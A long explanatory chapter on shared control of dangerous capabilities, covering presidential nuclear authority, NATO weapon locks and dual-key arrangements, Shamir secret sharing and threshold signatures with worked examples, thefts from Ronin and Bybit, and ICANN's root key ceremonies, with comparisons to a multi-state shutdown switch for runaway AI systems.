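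During the Cold War, the main justification for sole authority changed from preventing hasty use to making quick use possible. If early-warning satellites detected a missile attack, the president would probably have less than ten minutes to decide before the attack threatened the country's ability to respond. Requiring a second person's consent would use up some of that time, and that person might be asleep, out of reach or dead. Sole authority also makes the threat of retaliation more credible, because an enemy cannot block it by disabling one extra official. And it keeps the decision with an elected civilian, which was Truman's original concern.

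The need for speed does not always keep the decision with the president, however. In the 1950s communications were so poor that President Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him. For about a decade from 1957, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing these orders, and he did. Later governments withdrew the remaining advance permissions, partly because better warning and communications had made them less necessary.

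Some people want a second person to have to consent to a nuclear order, because every safeguard described so far checks only whether the order comes from the president, not whether the president is fit to give it. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any nuclear order with him or the Secretary of State. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, asked to be told if President Trump gave such an order, though neither he nor Schlesinger had the legal power to stop one.

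*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a case in which requiring more than one officer's consent stopped a nuclear launch. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The submarine surfaced and went home. This single case doesn't show how often a second opinion would help, but it does show that people with the same information can reach different conclusions.

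Defenders of the present system reply that officers already provide a check. Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that a president who suddenly asked for a nuclear strike in peacetime would be asked why, and that officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that the president would need many people to cooperate and that their questions would slow the process.

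This check is reassuring if a president becomes irrational in peacetime, but less so in a war, when far more orders are arguably legal. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, suggested to Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if officials could show that it would save 170 million Americans. Weaver sees little danger of an unprovoked launch but thinks not much protects against a president who is erratic in wartime. The check also depends on a handful of senior officers. Launch crews in underground centres do not learn why an order was given and have to presume that it is legal.

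The argument from civilian control is weaker than it looks, because if no other civilian has the right to refuse an order, only disobedience by generals can stop it. Knight-Boyle quotes the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman, who think it unreliable and constitutionally dangerous to depend on military disobedience without clear legal backing.

The need for speed is a strong argument for letting a president alone order nuclear retaliation, but not for letting a president alone start a nuclear war, since that decision usually has no ten-minute deadline. A rule could require a second official's consent only when no nuclear attack is under way. The rule might still be hard to apply in a fast-moving crisis, and a president could try to dismiss an official who refused. It would also worry allies. NATO's strategy during the Cold War was to use nuclear weapons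 first if it was losing a conventional war, and any limit on an American president's ability to do so made that threat less believable. Credibility is the best remaining argument for sole authority over first use, though it is much harder to measure than the time available for a decision.

### Weapons on allied soil

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, NATO agreed that the United States would base medium-range missiles in Europe and store warheads there for its allies' forces to use in wartime. Allied crews would fly the aircraft or operate the missiles, while American troops kept custody of the warheads, as American law required until a war began.

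In late 1960 members of the US Congress's atomic energy committee visited 15 nuclear sites in eight countries and found that US custody of the weapons was often only nominal. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that for practical purposes the United States had handed over the weapons and kept only "a token custody". One base depended on ordinary telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris. The committee worried about spies, saboteurs and unstable governments, and Holifield mentioned the possibility of "a Colonel's Revolt".

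The inspectors saw armed aircraft on runways, ready to take off, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At a German airfield, one young American with a rifle stood guard. According to an account quoted in *Nuclear Command and Control*, the inspectors asked the guard what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off with the bomb. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

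The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, saw no need for change. A State Department lawyer who read their 1961 paper on custody got the impression that units in the field would use their weapons as they saw fit without waiting for the president, according to documents summarised in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020). President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were worried enough to stop sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans to lock them, according to the National Security Archive.

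### What Kennedy ordered

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes that a lock might serve, in order of difficulty:

- stopping a single disturbed person
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
- keeping a weapon unusable after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it

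Wiesner thought that existing measures already dealt, at least in part, with the disturbed individual. Fully guaranteeing that a seized weapon would stay unusable required developing a way for it to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The equipment then available offered protection somewhere between these two levels, but Wiesner believed it would certainly deter troops from using a weapon without permission.

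On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest of the five programmes Wiesner had set out. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160, 1962) committed the United States to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether allied or American forces held them. The narrowest programme would have covered only the missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but Kennedy signed it four months before the crisis began.

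Holifield's committee had wanted locks on the weapons that allies might seize, but objected to locks on weapons that only Americans controlled. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, agreed. He told the committee that a rushed locking device could leave American troops "disarmed in effect" if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code.

Wiesner had already answered this objection in his advice to Kennedy. Any level of command could hold the number that opened the lock, and in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready, and as exposed to wrongful use, as it had been without a lock. The locks let the leadership decide how much wrongful use to risk to avoid wrongful blocking, and change that decision as a crisis developed.

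Wiesner expected the installation to take until August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority in March 1963.

### One lock or two keys

The United States began supplying Thor missiles to Britain in the late 1950s. British crews operated the missiles, but the United States owned the warheads. Launching an armed missile required both a British key and an American key, a system known as dual-key control.

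A lock whose code only the United States holds stops an ally from using a weapon without American consent, but it does not stop the United States from using the weapon without the ally's consent. A system with two keys, one held by each government, restrains both, and neither has to trust the other's handling of secret codes.

| Arrangement | Consent that the equipment requires | How the ally could prevent use |
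|---|---|---|
| American weapon and crew on allied soil, with an American lock | American | By obstructing the base |
| American warhead on an allied aircraft or missile, with an American lock | American | By ordering its own crew not to act |
| Thor missile in Britain | American and British | By withholding its key |

In the middle row, the ally's control depends on whether its troops obey their own government. European officials worried that their units might take nuclear orders directly from NATO's supreme commander, an American general, before their governments had agreed. In 1967, West Germany asked for the right to confirm any limited nuclear strike by its own forces under his command.

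Dual-key control also has drawbacks. If either government hesitates or loses contact with its officer, the missile can't be launched. Although the two keys reassured Britain, they alarmed the people responsible for enforcing American law, because they gave the ally more control than some American lawmakers thought they had approved. Officials had assured Congress in 1958 that the warheads would stay separate, but Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, argued that once an American warhead sat on a British missile, the United States had at most joint custody of it. Ramey worked for the committee that had received those assurances.

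Once Britain had dual-key control, other allies wanted it too. Italy got it for the Jupiter missiles on its soil and then asked for a say over every nuclear weapon in the country. The United States first offered a vague promise to follow NATO procedures, but gave way when the Italians were still not satisfied.

In 1983 Britain considered asking for a second key to the new American cruise missiles on its territory. *No Annihilation Without Representation* reports that ministers and officials decided against it, partly because the request would imply that they had lost confidence in the Americans and partly because Italy would then want the same. Britain still had some practical control. The missiles could be fired from inside their bases, but the plan was to drive them to firing areas outside, which would require British cooperation. A US Senate report described this need for cooperation as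 a potential veto.

### Why the Multilateral Force failed

As Soviet missiles became able to reach American cities, some Europeans doubted that a president would risk those cities to defend Europe. In the early 1960s the United States promoted a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries, to give the allies a real share in nuclear defence.

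The plan never resolved whether the United States would keep its veto. If it did, the force could not help in the case that worried Europeans most, when America hesitated. If it gave the veto up, other governments could start a nuclear war in which American cities would be among the first targets. Putting sailors from every country on each ship could make a missile harder to steal, but it did not settle who had the right to fire one.

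Voting rules raised the same difficulty. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that all 15 members decide by consensus in peacetime, but that in war a majority within a group of five could authorise nuclear use. Three countries without nuclear weapons could outvote the United States and Britain and order the use of weapons those two had supplied. An American president would have been very unlikely to obey. NATO's Secretary General, Dirk Stikker, had suggested weighted votes or a small deciding group in 1962, and the United States had rejected both.

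The joint fleet also faced political obstacles. France was building its own nuclear force and Britain already had one, so neither needed the fleet as much as West Germany did, and many people in both East and West disliked the idea of a German role in firing nuclear weapons. Even enthusiastic members would have had to agree on the veto. By the mid-1960s NATO had given up on sharing the weapons themselves, and in December 1966 it created the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss nuclear policy in peacetime.

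### Consultation without a veto

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent, which gave each country a veto. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that arrangement. When Prime Minister Attlee asked Truman in 1950 for a written promise of consultation, Truman expressed only a desire to keep him informed.

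NATO's Athens Guidelines of May 1962 tied consultation among the allies to the kind of attack. If the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons, there would be very little chance to consult. If it launched a large conventional invasion, the allies expected to consult. If it launched a smaller attack that NATO's conventional forces could not stop, they agreed to consult before using nuclear weapons. The guidelines did not specify how the allies would consult, and that summer Kennedy's senior military adviser told him that NATO had never officially defined the procedure for reaching a decision.

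This was at least partly deliberate. In 1968 NATO's staff sent members a questionnaire asking who would take the final decision and what role each body would have. Every ally answered except the United States, which chose not to. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird explained that detailed procedures could paralyse the alliance and tempt the Soviet Union to test it. When British and Canadian representatives suggested a veto for NATO's council, American officials objected that an enemy could then stop a nuclear response by knocking out one channel of communication.

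The allies accepted some of this reasoning. West Germany was the likeliest battlefield and had the most reason to want a veto, but its officials saw that "several fingers on the 'safety catch'" would weaken deterrence, and that a slow decision could mean more destruction inside Germany. Some Danish officials did not want much influence over the use of nuclear weapons, because voters who knew that their government had a say would press it to refuse their use. In 1968 the allies obtained "special weight" for the views of the countries most affected, such as those whose territory NATO would use the weapons on or from, but the nuclear powers still took the final decision.

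Vague rules let the governments avoid an open quarrel but left soldiers unsure what to do. When asked after a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, Lemnitzer said he put them on the Secretary General's desk. In 1975 American officials worried about how long such requests took to reach the allies' capitals. An assessment of a 1977 exercise found that players tended to skip the difficult work of getting 15 countries to go to war together.

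Consultation could also have warned the enemy. In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told some of its stations to watch for NATO's nuclear consultations as a sign that an attack was coming. The KGB's description of the procedure was mostly accurate, so the vagueness may have confused the allies more than the Soviet Union.

*No Annihilation Without Representation* concludes that NATO protected its unity in peacetime at the risk of chaos in war. No war tested the arrangement, so nobody knows how bad the chaos would have been. The allies could accept it because they mostly trusted the United States, needed its protection, and could still withhold their own troops and bases. Rivals who shared control of something as powerful as nuclear weapons, such as a switch that could shut down one another's data centres, would have much less reason to accept a promise that the strongest member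 would consult them if time permitted.

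## Splitting a key among several holders

Rivals unwilling to rely on a promise of consultation could ask for equipment that does not work without their consent. Britain had this with its Thor missiles, but the two-key system let either government block a launch. The usual compromise is a threshold (k of n) rule, which lets any k of the n holders act together but not fewer. Minuteman missiles follow such a rule, as a launch needs votes from two of five centres.

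Physical locks are an impractical way to require that a minimum number of people act together. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open together, but no five can. For every group of five, the cabinet needs a lock that none of those five can open and each of the other scientists can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method for digital secrets gives each scientist a single number instead.

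### Points on a line

Secret sharing splits a key into parts, called shares, so that a set number of shares restores the key and fewer reveal nothing about it. Cutting the key into pieces does not achieve this, because someone who holds half of an eight-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities left to try instead of 100 million.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to restore it. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

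f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means that numbers wrap around after 16, as hours do on a clock, so 17 counts as 0 and 22 counts as 5. The first holder receives f(1) = 12, the second receives f(2) = 0, and the third receives f(3) = 5. The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody.

The first and third holders can restore the secret by redrawing the line. Between their points, x rises by 2 and the value goes from 12 to 5. That is a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. The secret is the line's value one step back from the first share, which is 12 − 5 = 7.

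The first holder knows only that the line has the value 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12; if it were 1, the slope would be 11, and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so all 17 are still equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

This is only true because the numbers wrap around. In ordinary arithmetic the third share would be 22, and its holder would know that 22 is the secret plus a multiple of 3. The secret would then have to be 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 or 16, which rules out 11 of the 17 possibilities.

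Real systems do the same with a modulus that is dozens of digits long. It has to be a prime number so that the division always works. For a higher threshold, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to pin down:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (modulo p)

Here s is the secret, p is the prime, and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. With k = 3 the curve is a parabola, and it takes three points to determine it.

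Some holders can have more shares than others, much as Intelsat's members had different numbers of votes. In Shamir's example, signing a company's cheques takes three shares. Ordinary executives have one each, vice-presidents have two and the president has three, so the president can sign alone. This is convenient, but it also lets a thief sign cheques after stealing only the president's card.

*Nuclear Command and Control* traces some of the early interest in secret sharing to the fear that a Soviet strike could kill the leadership and leave American weapons locked. The textbook gives a hypothetical British rule for the same emergency, under which any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon. Giving each minister three shares and each general two, and requiring six shares to arm a weapon, would enforce this rule.

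### Keys that nobody ever holds

Shamir's scheme protects a key in storage, but the dealer has the whole key at the start, and the device that combines the shares has it at the end. Shamir suggested that a cheque-signing machine could rebuild the key, sign and then destroy its copy. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could keep that copy and sign without the holders from then on.

Threshold signatures let the holders sign a message without anyone ever assembling the key. A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message and a secret key, and that anyone can check without knowing the key. In a threshold signature scheme, each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one.

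The same small numbers illustrate this. The first and third holders could also have found the secret by multiplying their shares by 10 and 8 and adding the results, since 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which is 7 modulo 17. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part. Suppose a signature were simply the message times the key, and the message were 4. The correct signature would be 4 × 7 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. The first holder computes 4 × 12 and the third computes 4 × 5, which are 14 and 3 modulo 17. Combining these with the same multipliers gives 10 × 14 + 8 × 3 = 164, which is also 11 modulo 17. The holders have produced the correct signature without either learning that the key is 7.

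This toy version is useless in practice because anyone could divide the signature by the message and get the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. Unlike the secrecy of Shamir's shares, their security therefore depends on a cryptographic algorithm, which may weaken over the years.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder privately picks a random line, keeps one point on it and sends a different point to each of the other holders. Each holder then adds up the points it has, including its own. Suppose the three holders pick 3 + 2x, 9 + x and 12 + 2x. The first holder adds the lines' values at x = 1, which are 5, 10 and 14, and gets 29, or 12 modulo 17. The second and third holders get 0 and 5. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 24 + 5x, which is 7 + 5x modulo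 17. Nobody chose the 7 this time, and no single holder knows it.

A dishonest holder could disrupt this by sending points that do not lie on one line, so practical versions require each holder to publish extra information that lets the others check the points they receive. The details are easy to get wrong, and at least one published method for generating election keys this way turned out to be insecure.

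Share refreshing stops a thief from combining shares stolen at different times. If holders keep the same shares for ten years, a thief can steal one this year and another in five years. The holders therefore periodically change their shares by adding the values of a random line that starts at 0, such as 4x. The shares 12, 0 and 5 become 16, 8 and 0, which lie on the line 7 + 9x, and the secret is still 7. A thief who combines the first holder's old share, 12, with the third holder's new share, 0, gets the wrong secret, 1.

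Refreshing also helps when a member leaves. Shamir noted that removing a share works only if the departing holder makes it completely inaccessible, which the others cannot check. If they refresh their shares and give the departing member nothing, the old share cannot be combined with the new ones. But any k old shares from the same period still reveal the secret, so refreshing does not help if a thief already has that many or if enough holders still have their old shares in forgotten backups. In either case the members need a new key.

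### Choosing the threshold

If a key is split among seven holders with a threshold of five, five dishonest holders can misuse it and three absent ones can prevent its use. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" because a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block the action.

Suppose that each of n holders is corrupt with chance c and unavailable with chance u, independently of the others. Wrongful use requires at least k corrupt holders. Wrongful blocking requires at least n − k + 1 unavailable ones, since that leaves fewer than k. The binomial formula gives the chance of each:

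Wrongful use = the sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × cⁱ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Wrongful blocking = the sum, from i = n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n. For example, with seven holders, a threshold of five and a 5% chance that each holder is corrupt, there are 21 ways to pick exactly five corrupt holders, each with a probability of 0.05⁵ × 0.95². The total is about 0.0006%, and the chances of six or seven corrupt holders add almost nothing.

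If each holder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the results are:

| Threshold | Wrongful blocking | Wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse one error would be than the other. Suppose the members need to use the key once in the period that these figures cover. Raising the threshold from four to five increases the chance of wrongful blocking by about 2.3 percentage points and reduces the chance of wrongful use by about 0.019 points, so it is worthwhile only if wrongful use would do over 120 times as much harm as wrongful blocking. That could easily be true of a nuclear weapon, but it is much less obvious for a switch that stops runaway AI, because failing to use the switch could also be a catastrophe.

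The formula treats corruption and absence separately, but a corrupt holder can also refuse to take part. If corrupt holders always refused when the others wanted to act, the chance of blocking with a threshold of five would rise from 2.6% to 6.8%.

Experts can misjudge this tradeoff too. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the decryption key. All three had to take part to count the votes. Schneier writes in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that this was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding. One trustee was Moti Yung, a pioneer of threshold cryptography who had helped invent share refreshing in 1991. He lost his part, so nobody could ever find out the result.

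According to heise online's *WTF*, the society had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. It repeated the election and decided to require only two of the three trustees in future (Slashdot, *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key*, 2025). At the error rates used above, this would reduce the chance of blocking from 27% to 2.8% and raise the chance of misuse from 0.01% to 0.7%. The change is probably worthwhile for a society whose members mostly trust one another.

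### When three holders answer to one government

The figures so far assume that the seven holders are independent. Suppose instead that three of them answer to one government, so these three are either all corrupt or all honest, and either all available or all unavailable. The government has the same error rates as any other holder, and the other four holders are still independent.

| Threshold | Wrongful blocking | Wrongful use |
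|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 7 | 10.3% | 0.07% |

Both errors become more likely at every threshold. When only three holders have to approve, the government can act alone, so the chance of wrongful use is at least the government's own 5%. When five have to approve, the other four cannot act without the government, so the chance of blocking is at least 10%. Wrongful use is still unlikely at that threshold, but its probability is over 100 times that given by the simple formula.

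Adding holders who answer to the same party can make both blocking and misuse more likely. If the government gave up two of its three shares, five independent holders would remain. Requiring three of the five would give a 0.9% chance of blocking and a 0.12% chance of misuse, both lower than with four of the original seven. Members who count the holders without asking whom they answer to will therefore overestimate their protection.

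Holders who answer to different governments may still share a weakness. If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in software they all use exposes all seven shares at once, the chance of wrongful use is at least 1% at every threshold. Raising the threshold from five to seven would then make blocking much more likely and do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

Thefts of digital currency provide some evidence on how thresholds fail. Exchanges and networks often require several approvals to move large sums, and anyone can look up the resulting payments on a public ledger. In the two best-known cases, Ronin and Bybit, each approver had a complete key, and the system counted signatures instead of combining shares of a single key. These cases are therefore evidence about the k-of-n rule and the people who applied it, but not about Shamir's mathematics. They also cannot show how often thresholds fail, because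 attempts that obtain too few keys are rarely reported.

### Ronin: nine keys and one company

Ronin is a network that supports the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022 it held players' money in a "bridge", which let them move digital currency between Ronin and the much larger Ethereum network. Nine computers called validators could sign withdrawals, and Ronin's *Community Alert* explained that each withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

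Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators, one fewer than the threshold. Another belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, when traffic on the network was too heavy for it to handle easily, the Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody cancelled the permission.

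The following March, attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee and used that employee's access to enter the company's systems. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, they gained control of the company's four keys and used the forgotten permission to obtain the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million units of a digital currency tied to the dollar. Blockworks put the loss at roughly $625 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

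If nine validators were independent and each had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of getting five corrupt signatures would be 0.003%. But one company's systems could produce all five, so the real chance was at least as high as the chance of someone breaking into that company. The threshold had stopped protecting the network in November, four months before the theft, although all nine keys still had the same holders.

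*Nuclear Command and Control* had warned of this danger in banks, where two officers may have to approve a large payment. It advises banks never to let their delegation rules give one person both keys. Delegation usually has a good reason. The Axie DAO allowed it to help players during a busy period, and a shared system that never let one holder stand in for another would wrongly block more actions. A permission that expired automatically would have met the same need without leaving Sky Mavis with a fifth signature.

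Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not. Ronin admitted it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and promised to require human approval for them. It also increased the number of validators from nine to 11 and planned to reach 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators will help if they are independent, but if most of them depend on Sky Mavis for software or staff, a thief could still get enough signatures by breaking into one company.

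A more recent theft shows that a single flaw can expose separate holders of a properly split key. In November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a network for exchanging digital currencies. The network's validators held shares of the keys to its vaults, and the attacker stole enough shares to produce valid signatures outside the network. The network had never requested these signatures, according to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026). Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* traces the theft to a flaw in an outside supplier's networking software, which ran on the validators' machines. Refreshing the shares would have helped only if it had happened between one theft of a share and the next, which left little time because the attacker had first connected to the network just a day earlier.

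### Bybit: approving the wrong payment

Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its customers' ether in a "cold wallet", which stores keys offline. Several employees had to approve any payment out of it, at least three according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The exchange used software from an outside company, Safe, to prepare payments and show them to the employees.

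On 21 February 2025 the employees approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. Hackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the software so that the screen showed this transfer while the employees signed a different transaction. The thieves took 401,347 ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed a group of North Korean hackers that the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

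The hackers got genuine signatures from honest employees by altering what they saw on screen, so they did not need to steal keys or bribe anybody. Requiring ten signatures would probably not have helped if all ten signers had looked at the same altered screen.

Accounts differ on who was at fault. Bybit (2025) emphasised that investigators had found no sign of a breach in its own systems and that the attack had completely deceived the signers. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that helped to trace the money, said that the employees had approved the payment without checking its full details on the separate devices that held their keys. Both accounts can be true, since the hackers broke into the supplier but Bybit had chosen to rely on that one supplier's screen to show its employees what they were signing. Checking a second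 device also helps only if it displays the payment in a form that a busy employee can understand.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests several measures that would have made the theft less likely. Bybit could have simulated each payment before signing to see where the money would go, checked the raw data instead of relying on the screen, or delayed large withdrawals to leave time to stop a bad one. The first two measures would help only if they ran on equipment that the hackers had not altered. A bank can delay a large payment for a day with little harm, but a shutdown switch that waited a day before stopping a runaway AI system might be useless.

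The Bybit theft was the largest of its kind until October 2026, when hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, another exchange. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the hackers started the first payments through the company's internal signing service. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the attacker might have hijacked the system that tells the vault to pay, without stealing the vault's key. Binance also lost time during the theft because it had to work out how to revoke access. The public accounts do not include the number of approvals its payments needed, so the theft is weaker evidence about thresholds than Bybit, but it shows that guarding a key well is of little use if an attacker controls the requests signed with it.

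A threshold therefore protects a shared system only if the holders are independent and can understand what they are approving. The five states with a joint AI shutdown switch could partly secure their independence by building their approval devices separately, with different suppliers and software, and by banning states from signing for one another. Separate devices would be expensive, and some states would be tempted to buy theirs from a neighbour.

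It is harder for the holders to know whether an order is justified. A device could reliably display which data centre an order would shut down, but it could not establish whether an AI system there was out of control. The state that hosts two thirds of the data centres may be the only one with direct evidence. If the other four states can only take its word, their signatures add little protection against a false alarm, however many signatures an order requires.

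## How the internet's root key is managed in public

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use to reach one another. A cryptographic key at the top of the system lets computers check that its answers are genuine. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, looks after this key through a service called IANA. The system has used a three-of-seven rule since 2010, and anyone can watch the process on video.

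### A chain of signatures

When somebody types www.example.org, their computer sends the name to a resolver, usually run by their internet provider or a company such as Google. If the resolver doesn't already have the address, it queries a root server. The root server has only the root zone, a short directory of who runs .org, .com, .jp and the other endings, so it refers the resolver to the servers for .org. Those servers refer it to the servers for example.org, which supply the address.

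The original design gave resolvers no reliable way to check these answers. An attacker whose forged reply arrived before the real one could send a bank's customers to a fake website. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the DNS, adds digital signatures. The owner of example.org signs the address, the operator of .org signs a hash of example.org's key, and the root's operators sign a hash of .org's key.

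No level above the root exists to confirm its key, so the resolver must already have a copy, called a trust anchor, which normally comes with its software. With one key at the top, a resolver needs only one trust anchor instead of one for each of more than a thousand domain endings.

The root uses two kinds of key. Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, signs the contents of the root zone with a zone-signing key. ICANN signs only the list of the root's keys, using a key-signing key. Verisign needs its key constantly because the root zone changes often, but ICANN can leave the key-signing key in a safe for nearly the whole year. A thief who stole Verisign's key could forge root records only until ICANN's signature on it expired. The separation does less to restrain ICANN, because whoever controls the key-signing key can approve a zone-signing key of their own.

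### A ceremony from start to finish

ICANN uses the key only in key ceremonies, which are scripted, witnessed and recorded procedures for creating or using an important cryptographic key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* ("KSK" stands for key-signing key) lists more than 60 ceremonies, usually four a year. They take place in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has all the necessary equipment, so a fire or earthquake at one would not destroy the only copy of the key.

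A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file containing the keys it wants signed for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). On the day, employees of ICANN and Verisign, outside auditors and volunteers pass through a series of locked doors into the ceremony room. ICANN records everyone who enters and leaves.

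The key is stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without revealing it. The module never connects to a network, so hackers cannot reach it remotely, and it can erase the key if it detects tampering, which makes it much less useful to a thief. One safe holds the modules, and another holds the smartcards that activate them, with each card in its own safe-deposit box. Different employees open the two safes, so one dishonest employee cannot open both.

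Seven volunteers, called crypto officers, serve each site, and each keeps the physical key to one of the boxes. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module, and none may be affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or PTI, the ICANN subsidiary that runs IANA. ICANN's staff therefore need outsiders to reach the cards, although the staff control access to everything else. The participants compare the serial number on each tamper-evident bag with the record from the previous ceremony to check that nobody has swapped a card or a device.

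Next, staff start a laptop that has no network connection and load Verisign's file. Before the module signs anything, the participants compare the file's hash with the one Verisign calculated from the original, so Verisign confirms its request by a separate route. Bybit's employees had no such check and relied on the screen in front of them. If the hashes match, the module signs the keys, and staff send the result to Verisign, put everything back into sealed bags and return the bags to the safes.

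An ICANN employee follows a script step by step, and a witness notes the times and any departures from it. ICANN broadcasts the ceremony live and afterwards publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* collects these along with annual reports by an outside accounting firm. Anyone who later suspects misconduct can therefore check what happened without having been in the room.

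ICANN (2024) announced that its management of the root key had passed a fourteenth consecutive audit without an exception. Such an audit tests whether ICANN followed its stated controls, so a clean result is stronger evidence that it followed them than that the controls are good enough.

Another seven volunteers each hold a share of the key that decrypts ICANN's backups. Under the original rules, five of them could restore a backup into a new module. ICANN would need them only if it lost the working modules at both sites, so they do not normally attend.

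### The story of the seven keyholders

ICANN has published the names of the people who help manage the internet's root key from the start. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) named 21 people, with seven officers for each coast and a separate set of recovery-share holders. They included Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and engineers from Benin, Nepal, Russia and China. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) nevertheless describes a "secret group" that keeps the internet secure. This is a milder version of a popular story in which seven people hold "the keys to the internet" and could shut it down or restart it if they met.

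The story also exaggerates what these people can do. An officer has the key to a small metal box inside a safe that only ICANN's staff can open. A serving officer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the volunteers never handle the cryptographic key and that staff do the signing. Even all 14 officers together could not sign anything on their own.

A thief who had the root key could forge DNS answers but could not switch off the internet. The thief would still have to get the forged answers to a resolver, and most people's browsers would separately check the website's certificate. It would be more dangerous if ICANN could no longer use the key, because once the existing signatures expired, every resolver that checks signatures would start to reject answers, including those for websites that don't use DNSSEC. The root's managers therefore have to worry about someone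 wrongly blocking the key's use at least as much as about someone misusing it.

### What still depends on trust

ICANN's emergency plan is meant to keep a shortage of officers from wrongly blocking a key ceremony. If too few officers can attend, IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure v3.8* tells staff to find another date. If the signatures would expire first, staff are to drill open the safe-deposit boxes and film themselves doing it.

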